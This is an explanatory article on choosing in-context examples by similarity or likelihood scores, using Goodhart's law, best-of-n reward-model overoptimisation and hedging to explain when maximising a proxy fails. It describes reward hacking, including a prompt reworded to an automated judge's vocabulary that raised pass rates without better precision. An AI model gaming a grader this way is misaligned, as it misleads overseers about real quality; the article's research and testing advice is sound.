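# Choosing in-context examples by similarity or likelihood: how optimising a proxy score can fail

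## In-context examples, the scores used to choose them, and Goodhart's law

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to take up a task from worked examples in its prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. It became common practice after OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, turned out to handle many tasks this way. A user who wants film reviews sorted by sentiment can write out three reviews with their labels, then a fourth without one:

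```
Review: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat.   Sentiment: negative
Review: I left the cinema grinning.               Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back.          Sentiment: negative
Review: A warm film with a superb cast.           Sentiment:
```

The model continues the text, most likely with "positive". The prompt contains no instruction, so the first three lines specify the task. Each of those lines is a demonstration, meaning an input followed by its answer, with some reasoning in between for harder tasks.

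The choice of demonstrations matters a good deal. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, drew five random sets for a sentiment task and measured GPT-3's accuracy with each. Four sets gave between 93.9% and 95.8%, and the fifth gave 86.9%. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection*, cite earlier experiments on four classification tasks in which the gap between the best and worst random draws was larger, at more than 30%.

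### The pool, the selector and the cost of trial

Demonstrations usually come from a pool, a stock of candidates such as the training set of an existing dataset. The rule or model that picks from the pool is the selector, and k is the number of demonstrations it picks, either once for all questions or afresh for each. Qin and colleagues write down what the selector ought to achieve. In slightly simplified notation, the best selector h* is

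$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h}\ \sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(h(x_i),\,x_i)=y_i\big]$$

where x_i is a test question, y_i is its gold answer (the one the dataset records as correct), and h(x_i) is the set of demonstrations that selector h picks for that question. The bracket counts 1 when the model's output matches the gold answer and 0 otherwise. So the best selector is simply the one that gets the most test questions right.

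Finding it by trial is hopeless. The number of different sets of eight in a pool of 1,000 is

$$\binom{1000}{8}=\frac{1000!}{8!\;992!}\approx 2.4\times 10^{19}$$

A machine that tested a million sets per second would need about 760,000 years to try them all, even ignoring the 40,320 possible orders of the eight demonstrations in each set. A more basic obstacle is that testing sets on a question requires checking the model's answers against the right one, which nobody has yet for a new question.

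Practical selectors therefore maximise a proxy score, a cheaper quantity that stands in for accuracy. Most of these scores measure either similarity or likelihood.

### Similarity scores

A similarity score measures how close a demonstration's input lies to the new question. An encoder, which is a model that turns text into a list of numbers, gives each of them a vector called an embedding. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

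$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. With u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. With the same u and v = (4, −3), it is 0. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries or more.

Top-k retrieval then goes as follows:

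1. Encode the input of every candidate in the pool, once, and store the vectors.
2. When a new question arrives, encode it with the same encoder.
3. Compute the cosine between the question's vector and each stored vector.
4. Sort the candidates by cosine and keep the k highest.
5. Write those k inputs into the prompt with their answers, then the new question.

This standard version uses the answers only at the last step, so a demonstration gets the same score whether its label is right or wrong.

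### Likelihood scores

A likelihood score comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. Some selectors apply it to the demonstration itself, usually as perplexity. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words) w_1 to w_T,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t\mid w_{<t})\Big)$$

where w_{<t} stands for all the tokens before the t-th. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though it faced an even choice among four options at each step. Low perplexity means that the model found the text probable.

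Other selectors look at the answer that follows. With a demonstration (x_i, y_i) in front of a question x, the probability of an answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y\mid x_i,y_i,x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x_i,y_i,x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the right label for a review is "negative". If the model gives that label a probability of 0.7 after demonstration A and 0.4 after demonstration B, the selector ranks A higher. This score seems much closer to what the user wants than cosine similarity, but computing it requires the right answer. Engineers therefore compute it on training questions with known answers, and often train a retriever on the results. Another option is to score the question instead of the answer. *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable* (Schoch and Ji, 2025), a survey of how data affects in-context learning, describes a method that ranks each candidate by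 the probability GPT-3 gives to the new question, given the candidate's input.

The two families also differ in how much computation they need. Scoring a pool of 1,000 examples by similarity takes one encoding of the question and 1,000 quick multiplications with stored vectors. Computing likelihood directly takes 1,000 language model runs for every question. *Meta-Sel* (Wang and Jia, 2026) points out that many deployed systems have to score thousands of candidates per question, which rules out repeated model calls.

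### How similarity became the standard choice

Choosing examples by similarity took little computation, and it also worked. Liu and colleagues began with a small check on Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions. For each of 100 test questions, they gave GPT-3 either the ten nearest training examples or the ten farthest. GPT-3 matched a gold answer exactly on 46% of the questions with the nearest examples and on 31% with the farthest.

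They then built a selector, KATE, that retrieves the k most similar examples for each test question, and compared it with choosing the same number of examples at random. They tried several encoders, including RoBERTa-large, a general-purpose language model, and a version of it further trained on sentence pairs that people had labelled for logical relation and closeness of meaning. They used straight-line distance with the original model and cosine similarity with the further-trained one.

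| Task and measure | k | Random | Plain encoder | Tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, accuracy | 3 | 87.95 | 91.99 | 90.20 |
| ToTTo, describing tables, BLEU | 2 | 28.4 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Web Questions, exact match | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |

(BLEU measures the overlap in wording between a generated text and a human reference.)

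The paper's headline gains, 44.3% on ToTTo and 45.5% on Natural Questions, are relative to the random baseline. Each is about 13 points, which is still a lot for a change that doesn't alter the model. The Natural Questions result also beat T5, a smaller model that its developers had fine-tuned for the task and that scored 34.5 without access to outside documents. The film-review gain is less secure, because accuracy with random demonstrations had a standard deviation of 2.74 points over five draws, so a lucky draw could have come close to KATE's 91.99.

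Part of the gain came from the pool containing the answer. For a test question about which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan were modelled on, the retrieved demonstrations included nearly the same question, with an answer naming the Persian style. In other cases, the neighbours showed what kind of answer to give. When the question was where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3's answer was the Library of Congress after random demonstrations. It was Melvil Dewey, the gold answer, after neighbours in which the answers to other "where did it come from" questions were people's names. Copying alone doesn't explain the results, because when Liu and colleagues used the nearest neighbour's answer as the prediction, without GPT-3, they got 24.0 on Natural Questions, which is below the random baseline.

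They also varied the size of the pool from 1,000 examples to 70,000, with k fixed at 64. Results with retrieved demonstrations kept improving as the pool grew, while results with random ones barely changed. A larger pool lets the selector find closer neighbours, so in this range a higher score went with better answers, and there was no sign of a turning point.

Similarity has remained a reasonably good baseline since GPT-3. Wang and Jia compared 12 prompting and selection methods on four datasets of user requests, using five open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. Similarity retrieval was still a strong competitor, and no method was best in every case. Schoch and Ji likewise report that how useful similar demonstrations are, compared with varied ones, depends on the task and the dataset.

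### Goodhart's law

When a proxy usually helps, people are tempted to optimise it as far as they can. Goodhart's law, the best-known warning against this, began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted a quantity they could steer to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

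The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first to refer to "Goodhart's Law". In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (online since 2009).

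*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) states the law in a form that can be applied to a selector. A decision-maker faces a set of possible states s, cares about a goal G(s), and can observe a metric M(s). They keep only the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. This can happen in four ways, ranging from ordinary noise in the metric to manipulation by other people.

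For demonstrations, s is a set of k examples. G is the true objective, usually the share of new questions that the model answers correctly, though a user may also care about safe or fair behaviour. M is the proxy score, such as the average cosine similarity between the examples and the question. Selection pressure is how strongly the selector optimises M. Keeping the best 8 of 1,000 candidates applies more pressure than keeping the best 8 of 20.

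Papers on demonstration selection rarely mention Goodhart's law, and most of their experiments had other purposes. The law also fits their results imperfectly. For example, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies people who learn how a prediction formula works and alter their own data to get a more favourable prediction. A fixed pool of film reviews does not react to the selector, so any failure there has to come from the score, the pool, or the way the model uses the examples it gets.

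Cosine similarity might be a poor guide to accuracy on a task from the start, or it might track accuracy well among ordinary demonstrations but not among the most similar ones. Only the second case is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. A single comparison with random demonstrations isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so experimenters have to vary how strongly they select for similarity and measure accuracy at each level.

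Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify what happens to the goal as optimisation pressure on the proxy grows without limit. The goal may still reach its maximum, stay below it, or fall to its minimum. Selecting demonstrations from a finite pool never reaches that limit, so the natural comparison is with random selection, and there are three disappointing outcomes to look for.

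The mildest failure is a real gain that is smaller than the score suggested. A set of demonstrations might get 90% on the small test that a developer used to choose it and 84% on held-out data (questions that played no part in the choice), where random sets average 80%. The choice was still worth making, but it raised accuracy by four points rather than the ten suggested by the small test.

In the second outcome, the score goes up but accuracy is no better than with randomly chosen examples. Qin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 100 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, with four demonstrations per question. It answered 85% correctly with similar demonstrations and 84% with random ones, a difference of one question.

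In the third, similar demonstrations did worse than random ones. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the same experiment gave 76% with similar demonstrations and 79% with random ones. A difference of three questions in a hundred could easily be chance, and the random arm had the advantage of a vote over three different draws. The TriviaQA row in the table above is firmer evidence. The plain encoder's nearest neighbours scored 57.5, against 59.2 for random demonstrations, whose standard deviation over five draws was only 0.4. The tuned encoder, choosing the same number of demonstrations from the same pool, reached 62.4. This suggests that the plain encoder's problem was a poor measure of similarity more than excessive optimisation pressure, though it doesn't prove it.

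## What happens when an imperfect score is maximised

Selecting demonstrations by a score that is only weakly correlated with accuracy gives a small gain, even when nothing else goes wrong. Under simple assumptions, the size of this gain can be calculated with a short formula. Let U be the true accuracy of a set of demonstrations and P its proxy score. A selector draws n sets at random from the pool, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest P. Suppose U and P are jointly normal across random sets, so each has a bell-shaped distribution and average accuracy changes linearly with the score. Let r be their correlation and σ_U the standard deviation of accuracy.

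A set whose score is z standard deviations above the mean then has an expected accuracy r·z·σ_U above the mean. The top score among n sets lies on average a_n standard deviations up, where a_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. So the average gain over a random set is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{best of }n}]-\mathbb{E}[U]=r\,a_n\,\sigma_U$$

For 100 sets, a_n is about 2.5. If the spread is 4 points, choosing the set with the highest score gains 0.1 × 2.5 × 4 = 1 point when r = 0.1, and 6 points when r = 0.6.

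| Sets compared (n) | a_n | Gain at r = 0.1 | Gain at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.3 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.5 | 9.2 |

Adding candidates increases the gain slowly, because a_n grows roughly like the square root of 2 ln n. Starting from r = 0.1 and n = 100, doubling r adds one point, while comparing a hundred times as many sets adds half a point. Scoring every possible set of eight examples from a pool of 1,000 would gain less than 4 points at r = 0.1, if those sets were independent.

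These are averages, and single results vary widely around them, so a developer who tries a weakly correlated score once could easily do worse than the random baseline. With n = 100, the chosen set is worse than the average random set about 40% of the time at r = 0.1 and about 4% of the time at r = 0.6.

The assumption of a normal distribution is least plausible where accuracy is already high. In the sentiment experiment by Liu and colleagues, most random sets scored about 95%, so a set could do much worse than the typical one but not much better. Selecting by a good score would help there mostly by avoiding the bad sets. Top-k retrieval also differs from the formula's selector, since it ranks single demonstrations instead of whole sets.

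If r is positive, the formula implies that more selection always improves results on average. So if selecting more strongly on a score makes average results worse, at least one of the formula's assumptions must be false.

### Four forms of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart failure, and the mildest, which they call regressional, violates nothing. The metric equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing a high score partly means choosing lucky noise. A score of this kind is accuracy on a few dozen practice questions, which mixes the merit of a set with chance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected result when goal and noise are independent and normal. With noise that averages zero, it is

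$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid P=p]=\mathbb{E}[U]+\big(p-\mathbb{E}[P]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If accuracy has a spread of 4 points and noise has a spread of 3, the fraction of an above-average score that reflects accuracy is 16/25, or 0.64. The best of 100 sets then scores about 12.5 points above average, and 8 of those points come from accuracy. This matches the correlation formula with r = 0.8. The developer gains less than the score suggested but does not lose accuracy.

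It is debatable whether this is an example of Goodhart's law. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that regressional error doesn't feel like what the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it is very broad. The objection has some force here because practically every score for demonstrations is noisy, so the broad definition would count practically every selector as a failure, including those that gain 8 points.

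Extremal failure is closer to what people usually mean by Goodhart's law. Selecting for extreme scores favours cases where the score's usual relationship with the goal no longer holds, either because someone fitted a simple rule to ordinary cases or because a different mechanism takes over. Cosine similarity could fail this way. Among moderately similar demonstrations, a higher cosine may mean a better match of topic and format. But the highest-scoring candidates are near copies of the question, perhaps with one word changed that alters the correct answer, and the model may repeat the demonstration's answer even though it is wrong for the new question.

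In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. Extremal failure is therefore harder to foresee. For example, a developer who measures 50 random example sets and then deploys the highest-scoring of 10,000 has no observations near the deployed set.

In the causal form, someone intervenes on the score in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. For example, if a tool paraphrases every demonstration into the user's wording, the cosine similarity rises, but each demonstration still shows the same problem and solution. Manheim and Garrabrant use the causal label only for interventions like this. When a selector that only picks from a fixed pool is misled by a non-causal correlation, they classify the resulting errors as regressional or extremal. The distinction matters more as developers generate or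 rewrite demonstrations to fit a score.

The adversarial form needs another party with different aims, who knows how the selector works and shapes the candidates accordingly.

### How large errors change the result

Noise is harmless on average in the normal case because large errors are very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens when large errors are more common. They write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error independent of it, and look only at the candidates with the highest M.

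With normal errors, the correlation between M and G among these top candidates falls towards zero extremely slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising. The probability of a power-law error falls only as a power of its size. In one of the cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, an error ten times as large is only about 300 times as rare. With power-law errors and a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected goal first rises as selection gets stronger, then falls sharply, and finally returns to the value it had without any selection.

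An enormous score most likely comes from a single enormous error. If the goal cannot exceed 1, it contributes almost nothing to a score of 50, so the score no longer carries information about the goal. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for such errors, a metric with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal can already do harm if the selector keeps less than the top 14% of candidates. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

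Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach a similar conclusion for an unbounded goal. They assume that the errors are independent of the goal. If the errors have heavier tails than the goal, raising the threshold for M without limit returns the expected goal to its average without selection. If the errors have light enough tails, the expected goal grows without limit. They also examined two reward models (models trained to predict what people prefer) and found that the score distributions were mostly consistent with light tails. This is indirect evidence about the errors, and they add that errors and goal do not seem to be independent in practice.

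Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption and gave names to the possible outcomes:

| Name | What happens as selection increases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The metric stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum | Normal goal and normal error |
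| Weak | The expected goal stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed independent error |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal is low |

(El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more loosely, for any case in which further optimisation does harm.)

In the normal case, dependence between the goal and the error changes the size of the gain but not its direction, as long as the goal varies more than the error. With variances of 16 and 9, the goal accounts for 64% of a very high score if the two are independent, 59% if their correlation is +0.5, and 77% if it is −0.5. Dependence is far more harmful in the heavy-tailed example, where low goal values occur with large errors. With one choice of tail, each doubling of the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter.

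### Bounded scores and finite pools

These limit theorems apply only partly to demonstrations. Accuracy lies between 0 and 100%, and cosine similarity between −1 and 1. The probability of the gold answer cannot exceed 1 and perplexity cannot go below 1, so these likelihood scores are bounded at the end that selectors favour. The pool is also finite, and Kwa and colleagues note that a distribution over a finite set cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, although it may look heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

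A bounded score can't contain an enormous error. Suppose a score equalled accuracy plus an independent error with a fixed ceiling. A set of demonstrations could then score near the maximum only if its accuracy and error were both near their own maxima, so selecting ever more strongly for the score would eventually yield excellent sets. For a bounded score to fail at its maximum, its errors must depend on the set and be worst where the score is highest. The more likely danger for demonstrations is therefore that expected U falls as P approaches its maximum.

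Five possible outputs are enough to show the effect. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives each output a probability, a true value and a score, all between 0 and 1:

| Output | Probability | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

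The score is nearly right for the three most common outputs, which make up 96% of draws. A random draw has an expected value of 0.31. Keeping the highest-scoring of eight draws raises this to 0.68, mostly because it often selects output c. With 100 draws, it usually selects d or e instead, and the expected value falls to 0.29, slightly worse than a random draw. Some errors in a score do no harm. Wahi points out that overstating every output's value by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

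### Reward models and best-of-n selection

Engineers who build language models saw this bend before anyone measured it for demonstrations. In best-of-n sampling, one of their standard methods, a model writes n responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured the effect of pushing this kind of optimisation further. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

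To express how hard they had optimised, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they come apart. For best-of-n it has a simple form. Rank all possible responses by score and let u be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. An ordinary response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

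$$\mathrm{KL}\le\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

with equality when no scores tie. The bound is 3.6 for n = 100 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so best-of-n moves the distribution of outputs rather slowly.

The gold score rose at first and then declined. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve as

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The fitted gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The formula was chosen using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The paper attributes part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores to regressional failure, and the gold score's eventual decline mostly to extremal failure. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell later and more gradually.

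Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score they could reach grew with the square root of log M, which increases by only 40% over that range. In their theory, responses are independent normal draws, as in the correlation formula above, and the gain is at most proportional to

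$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, then, more selection adds nothing, because the score doesn't contain enough information about the goal. This probably holds for demonstrations as well. An off-the-shelf encoder has seen no evidence about which examples help a particular model, and searching a bigger pool doesn't supply any.

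### Four curves, and hedging

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four curves that true performance can follow as selection pressure on an imperfect score grows. Performance can improve throughout, worsen throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the peak of the rise-and-fall curve the hacking threshold.

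For best-of-n, a bounded true reward isn't enough to support the theorem's claim that the average true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. The theorem also needs the true reward to change direction no more than once as the score rises. Suppose the true reward at score percentile u is 0.5 + u − 1.5u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. Its average is 0.87 for a random response, rises to 0.94 at n = 2, falls to 0.56 at n = 50 and rises again to 0.92 at n = 1,000. A developer who has found one peak can't rule out another at a larger n, though a single peak is the natural first guess.

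Khalaf and colleagues' remedy is hedging, which means deliberately selecting less strongly on the score than one could. The simplest way is to compare fewer candidates. Another is soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is purely random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the setting at which slightly stronger selection would no longer change the true reward.

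They tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy they had made wrong only for the highest-scoring responses. In one version, the proxy agreed with the true reward except in the top 5% of responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. From about n = 50, well-tuned soft selection gave 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxy models on the preferences of a separate gold model. Some of these proxies disagreed with the gold model from the start, and the best setting for them was λ = 0, which means no selection.

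A drawback of hedging is that HedgeTune needs samples of the true reward. For demonstrations, that means measuring the accuracy of many sets on questions with known answers. The estimate is also least reliable for the highest-scoring sets, where it matters most, because only ten out of 200 measured sets fall in the top 5% of scores.

The KL bound needs more care than hedging does when the choice is among prompts, because it covers the selection of outputs from one fixed prompt. For a selector that compares 100 demonstration sets, the same formula describes how selection changes which sets get chosen. It does not limit how far the model's answers under the chosen set differ from its answers under another prompt. Wahi stresses that a small change of text can have a large effect on behaviour, while a long addition may have hardly any.

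A change of wording can raise a score substantially, as in a production system that Wahi describes. When a revised prompt used the vocabulary favoured by an automated judge, the share of rationales that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### Varying the pressure

Developers can rarely predict from theory alone where a particular score will stop working. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Because they worry about an irreversible loss of control, they conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. A bad set of demonstrations is much easier to undo, so a developer can look for the breaking point by raising the score until performance on test questions falls.

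In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on thousands of imperfect rewards in small simulated decision problems, such as finding a path across a grid. They varied the optimisation pressure and recorded the true reward at each level. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the pressure increased. That percentage depends on their mix of problems and can't be applied to choosing in-context examples, but it does suggest that this failure is common enough to test for and shouldn't simply be assumed.

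For demonstration sets, the test goes as follows:

1. Fix the model, the pool, the number of demonstrations and a held-out set of questions with known answers.
2. Choose several levels of pressure, for example n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.
3. At each level, draw n random sets, keep the one with the highest score and measure its accuracy. Repeat this many times.
4. Plot average accuracy against n.

If accuracy stays close to the random baseline at every level of optimisation, the score was weak from the start. If accuracy rises and then falls, the score failed when optimised too far. Three made-up scores show why testing a single level isn't enough. Random sets average 84.75% accuracy in all three cases. From the lowest-scoring sets to the highest, accuracy climbs evenly by 10 points with the sound score and by 1 point with the weak one. With the third score, accuracy climbs from 80% to 90% over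 the bottom 95% of sets, then drops to 70% at the highest score.

| Sets compared (n) | Sound score | Weak score | Breaking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| 4 | 87.8 | 85.1 | 86.5 |
| 11 | 88.9 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| 20 | 89.3 | 85.2 | 82.4 |
| 100 | 89.7 | 85.2 | 73.9 |

A developer who tried only n = 11 would find both the weak score and the breaking score within half a point of the random baseline, and might discard both. Only the weak score needs replacing, since the breaking score beats the baseline by nearly 2 points at n = 4. Measuring correlation across random sets wouldn't reveal the problem either. The breaking score's percentile correlates with accuracy at up to 0.66, because so few random sets fall in the region where the score fails.

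Differences of a point or two take some effort to detect. If the accuracy of chosen sets has a spread of 4 points, it takes about 130 repeats at each level to bring the standard error of the difference between two levels down to half a point. A cheaper design scores and measures N random sets once and reuses them for every n. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used an estimator of this type for responses. With the sets sorted from lowest to highest score, and U_(i) as the accuracy of the i-th, the average over all possible groups of n is

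$$\hat U_n=\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,U_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the probability that set i has the highest score in a random group of n sets. As n approaches N, the estimate depends on only a few sets, and at n = N it depends on just one. N should therefore be several times the largest n of interest.

Top-k retrieval needs a different way to vary the optimisation pressure. Enlarging the pool, as Liu and colleagues did, raises the pressure, but a larger pool also covers more topics and contains more of the answers. An experimenter can avoid this confound by keeping the pool fixed and moving down the ranking, first using the demonstrations ranked 1 to 8, then those ranked 9 to 16, and so on. If accuracy peaks below the top ranks, choosing the most similar demonstrations lowers accuracy. Comparing only the nearest examples with the farthest cannot reveal such a peak,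 because there are no points in between.

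## Close matches and copied answers

In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) coined the term "copying effect" for a model's tendency to repeat the answer of a demonstration that closely resembles the question. They measured it on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), open models that are now several generations old.

Lyu and colleagues started from an odd earlier result, that wrong labels in demonstrations often do little harm. GPT-J did about as well with random labels as with correct ones when the demonstrations were randomly chosen reviews, but random labels made it much worse when the demonstrations were the reviews nearest to the question. In one example, the question is a review that calls a player cool but not worth the price, and one of the three demonstrations warns that the player isn't worth any price. The model predicted "great" when that demonstration was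 labelled "great", and "terrible" when only that label was changed to "terrible".

They then put a demonstration identical to the question into the prompt, sometimes with the right label and sometimes with the wrong one. GPT-J's prediction matched the demonstration's label 90.8% of the time when that label was right and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. The figures for GPT-NeoX were 94.2% and 81.7%, so the larger model copied more.

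### Nearest sentences with random labels

In the same paper, Lyu and colleagues wanted demonstrations for tasks that have no labelled examples, so they took sentences from a corpus of about 160 million paragraphs and labelled them at random. One selector picked the 16 sentences nearest to the question by cosine similarity, and another picked 16 at random. Both used the same corpus, labelling and model, which makes the comparison an unusually clean test of maximising similarity as a proxy.

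The corpus covered the subject areas of six of the nine test datasets. Lyu and colleagues also tried two ways of choosing an answer. "Direct" scoring picks the label that is most probable after the question, while "channel" scoring picks the label that makes the question's text most probable.

| Model and scoring | Covered, nearest | Covered, random | Not covered, nearest | Not covered, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
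| GPT-J, channel | 58.5 | 60.7 | 56.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-J, direct | 59.9 | 59.4 | 53.9 | 56.1 |
| GPT-NeoX, channel | 55.1 | 50.5 | 52.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, direct | 62.2 | 58.9 | 59.8 | 63.5 |

(The paper prints 55.1 as the average for GPT-NeoX with channel scoring and nearest sentences outside the corpus. The three scores behind it, 63.5, 62.8 and 29.9, average 52.1.)

In the top row, the most similar sentences scored 6.6 points lower than random ones on the three datasets outside the corpus. Results with random sentences had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points there, so this gap is fairly reliable. The 2.2-point loss on the six covered datasets is weaker evidence, because nearly all of it comes from one set of product reviews, and the most similar sentences did better on three of the six. Results with direct scoring were much noisier. The loss also doesn't appear in every row. With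 GPT-NeoX, the most similar sentences beat random ones by 3 to 5 points on the covered datasets.

Lyu and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps show whether similarity was a poor score from the start or failed because the selector optimised it too far. They retrieved the 4,096 nearest sentences and drew 16 of them at random, which worked better than taking the 16 nearest for every model they tried. Even the 4,096th sentence is an extremely close match in a corpus of that size, so the damage came from narrowing the choice further to the very nearest. This fits Goodhart's law in the strict sense, although two levels of selection pressure are too few to show how performance changes across the whole range.

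There is also fairly direct evidence that copying was the cause. When Lyu and colleagues switched off the attention heads (components that move information from one part of the text to another) most responsible for copying, accuracy rose with every way of choosing sentences. Copying did the most harm when the nearest sentences were chosen.

Their remedy, Z-ICL, replaces each of the nearest sentences with the sentence next to it in the corpus, which tends to be on the same subject but matches less exactly. It also writes the labels as synonyms, so that a copied label is not a valid answer. For example, the demonstrations use "good" where the possible answers are "great" and "terrible". With channel GPT-J, Z-ICL reached 65.8% on the covered datasets and 67.7% on the others, well above both selectors in the table. With both changes, a larger corpus gave better results, so closeness to the question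 was useful once the model had less to copy.

### When copying pays

A small formula shows when copying helps. None of these papers states it, and it leaves a lot out. Suppose the model copies the answer of a close demonstration with probability c, and otherwise answers as it would have done without copying. Let q be the chance that the copied answer is right for the new question, and a the accuracy without copying. Then

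$$\text{accuracy}=c\,q+(1-c)\,a=a+c\,(q-a)$$

Greater similarity raises c, so it helps only if q is larger than a, that is, if the neighbour's answer is more reliable than the model's own.

Suppose a model gets 80% right on a two-label task when it doesn't copy. In a pool with clean labels, close neighbours might share the question's label 90% of the time (q). If greater similarity raises the copying rate c from 0.1 to 0.6, accuracy rises from 81% to 86%. With random labels, q is 50%, and the same rise in c lowers accuracy from 77% to 62%, even though the cosine ranking would be the same in both pools.

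The formula also gives a better estimate of copying than the raw percentages from the identical-demonstration test. GPT-J could match a correct label either by copying it or by answering correctly without copying, so c + (1 − c)a = 0.908. It could match a wrong label either by copying it or by making a mistake without copying, and with two labels this gives c + (1 − c)(1 − a) = 0.739. Adding the two equations gives 1 + c = 1.647. GPT-J therefore copied about 65% of the time, and its accuracy was about 74% when it didn't copy. For GPT-NeoX, both figures are about 76%.

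In the channel GPT-J experiment, nearest sentences did worst on the same product reviews, scoring 62.1% against 77.8% for random sentences. If random sentences cause no copying, c must be about 0.56 to produce that drop. This is a little below the 0.65 for an exact duplicate, which makes sense.

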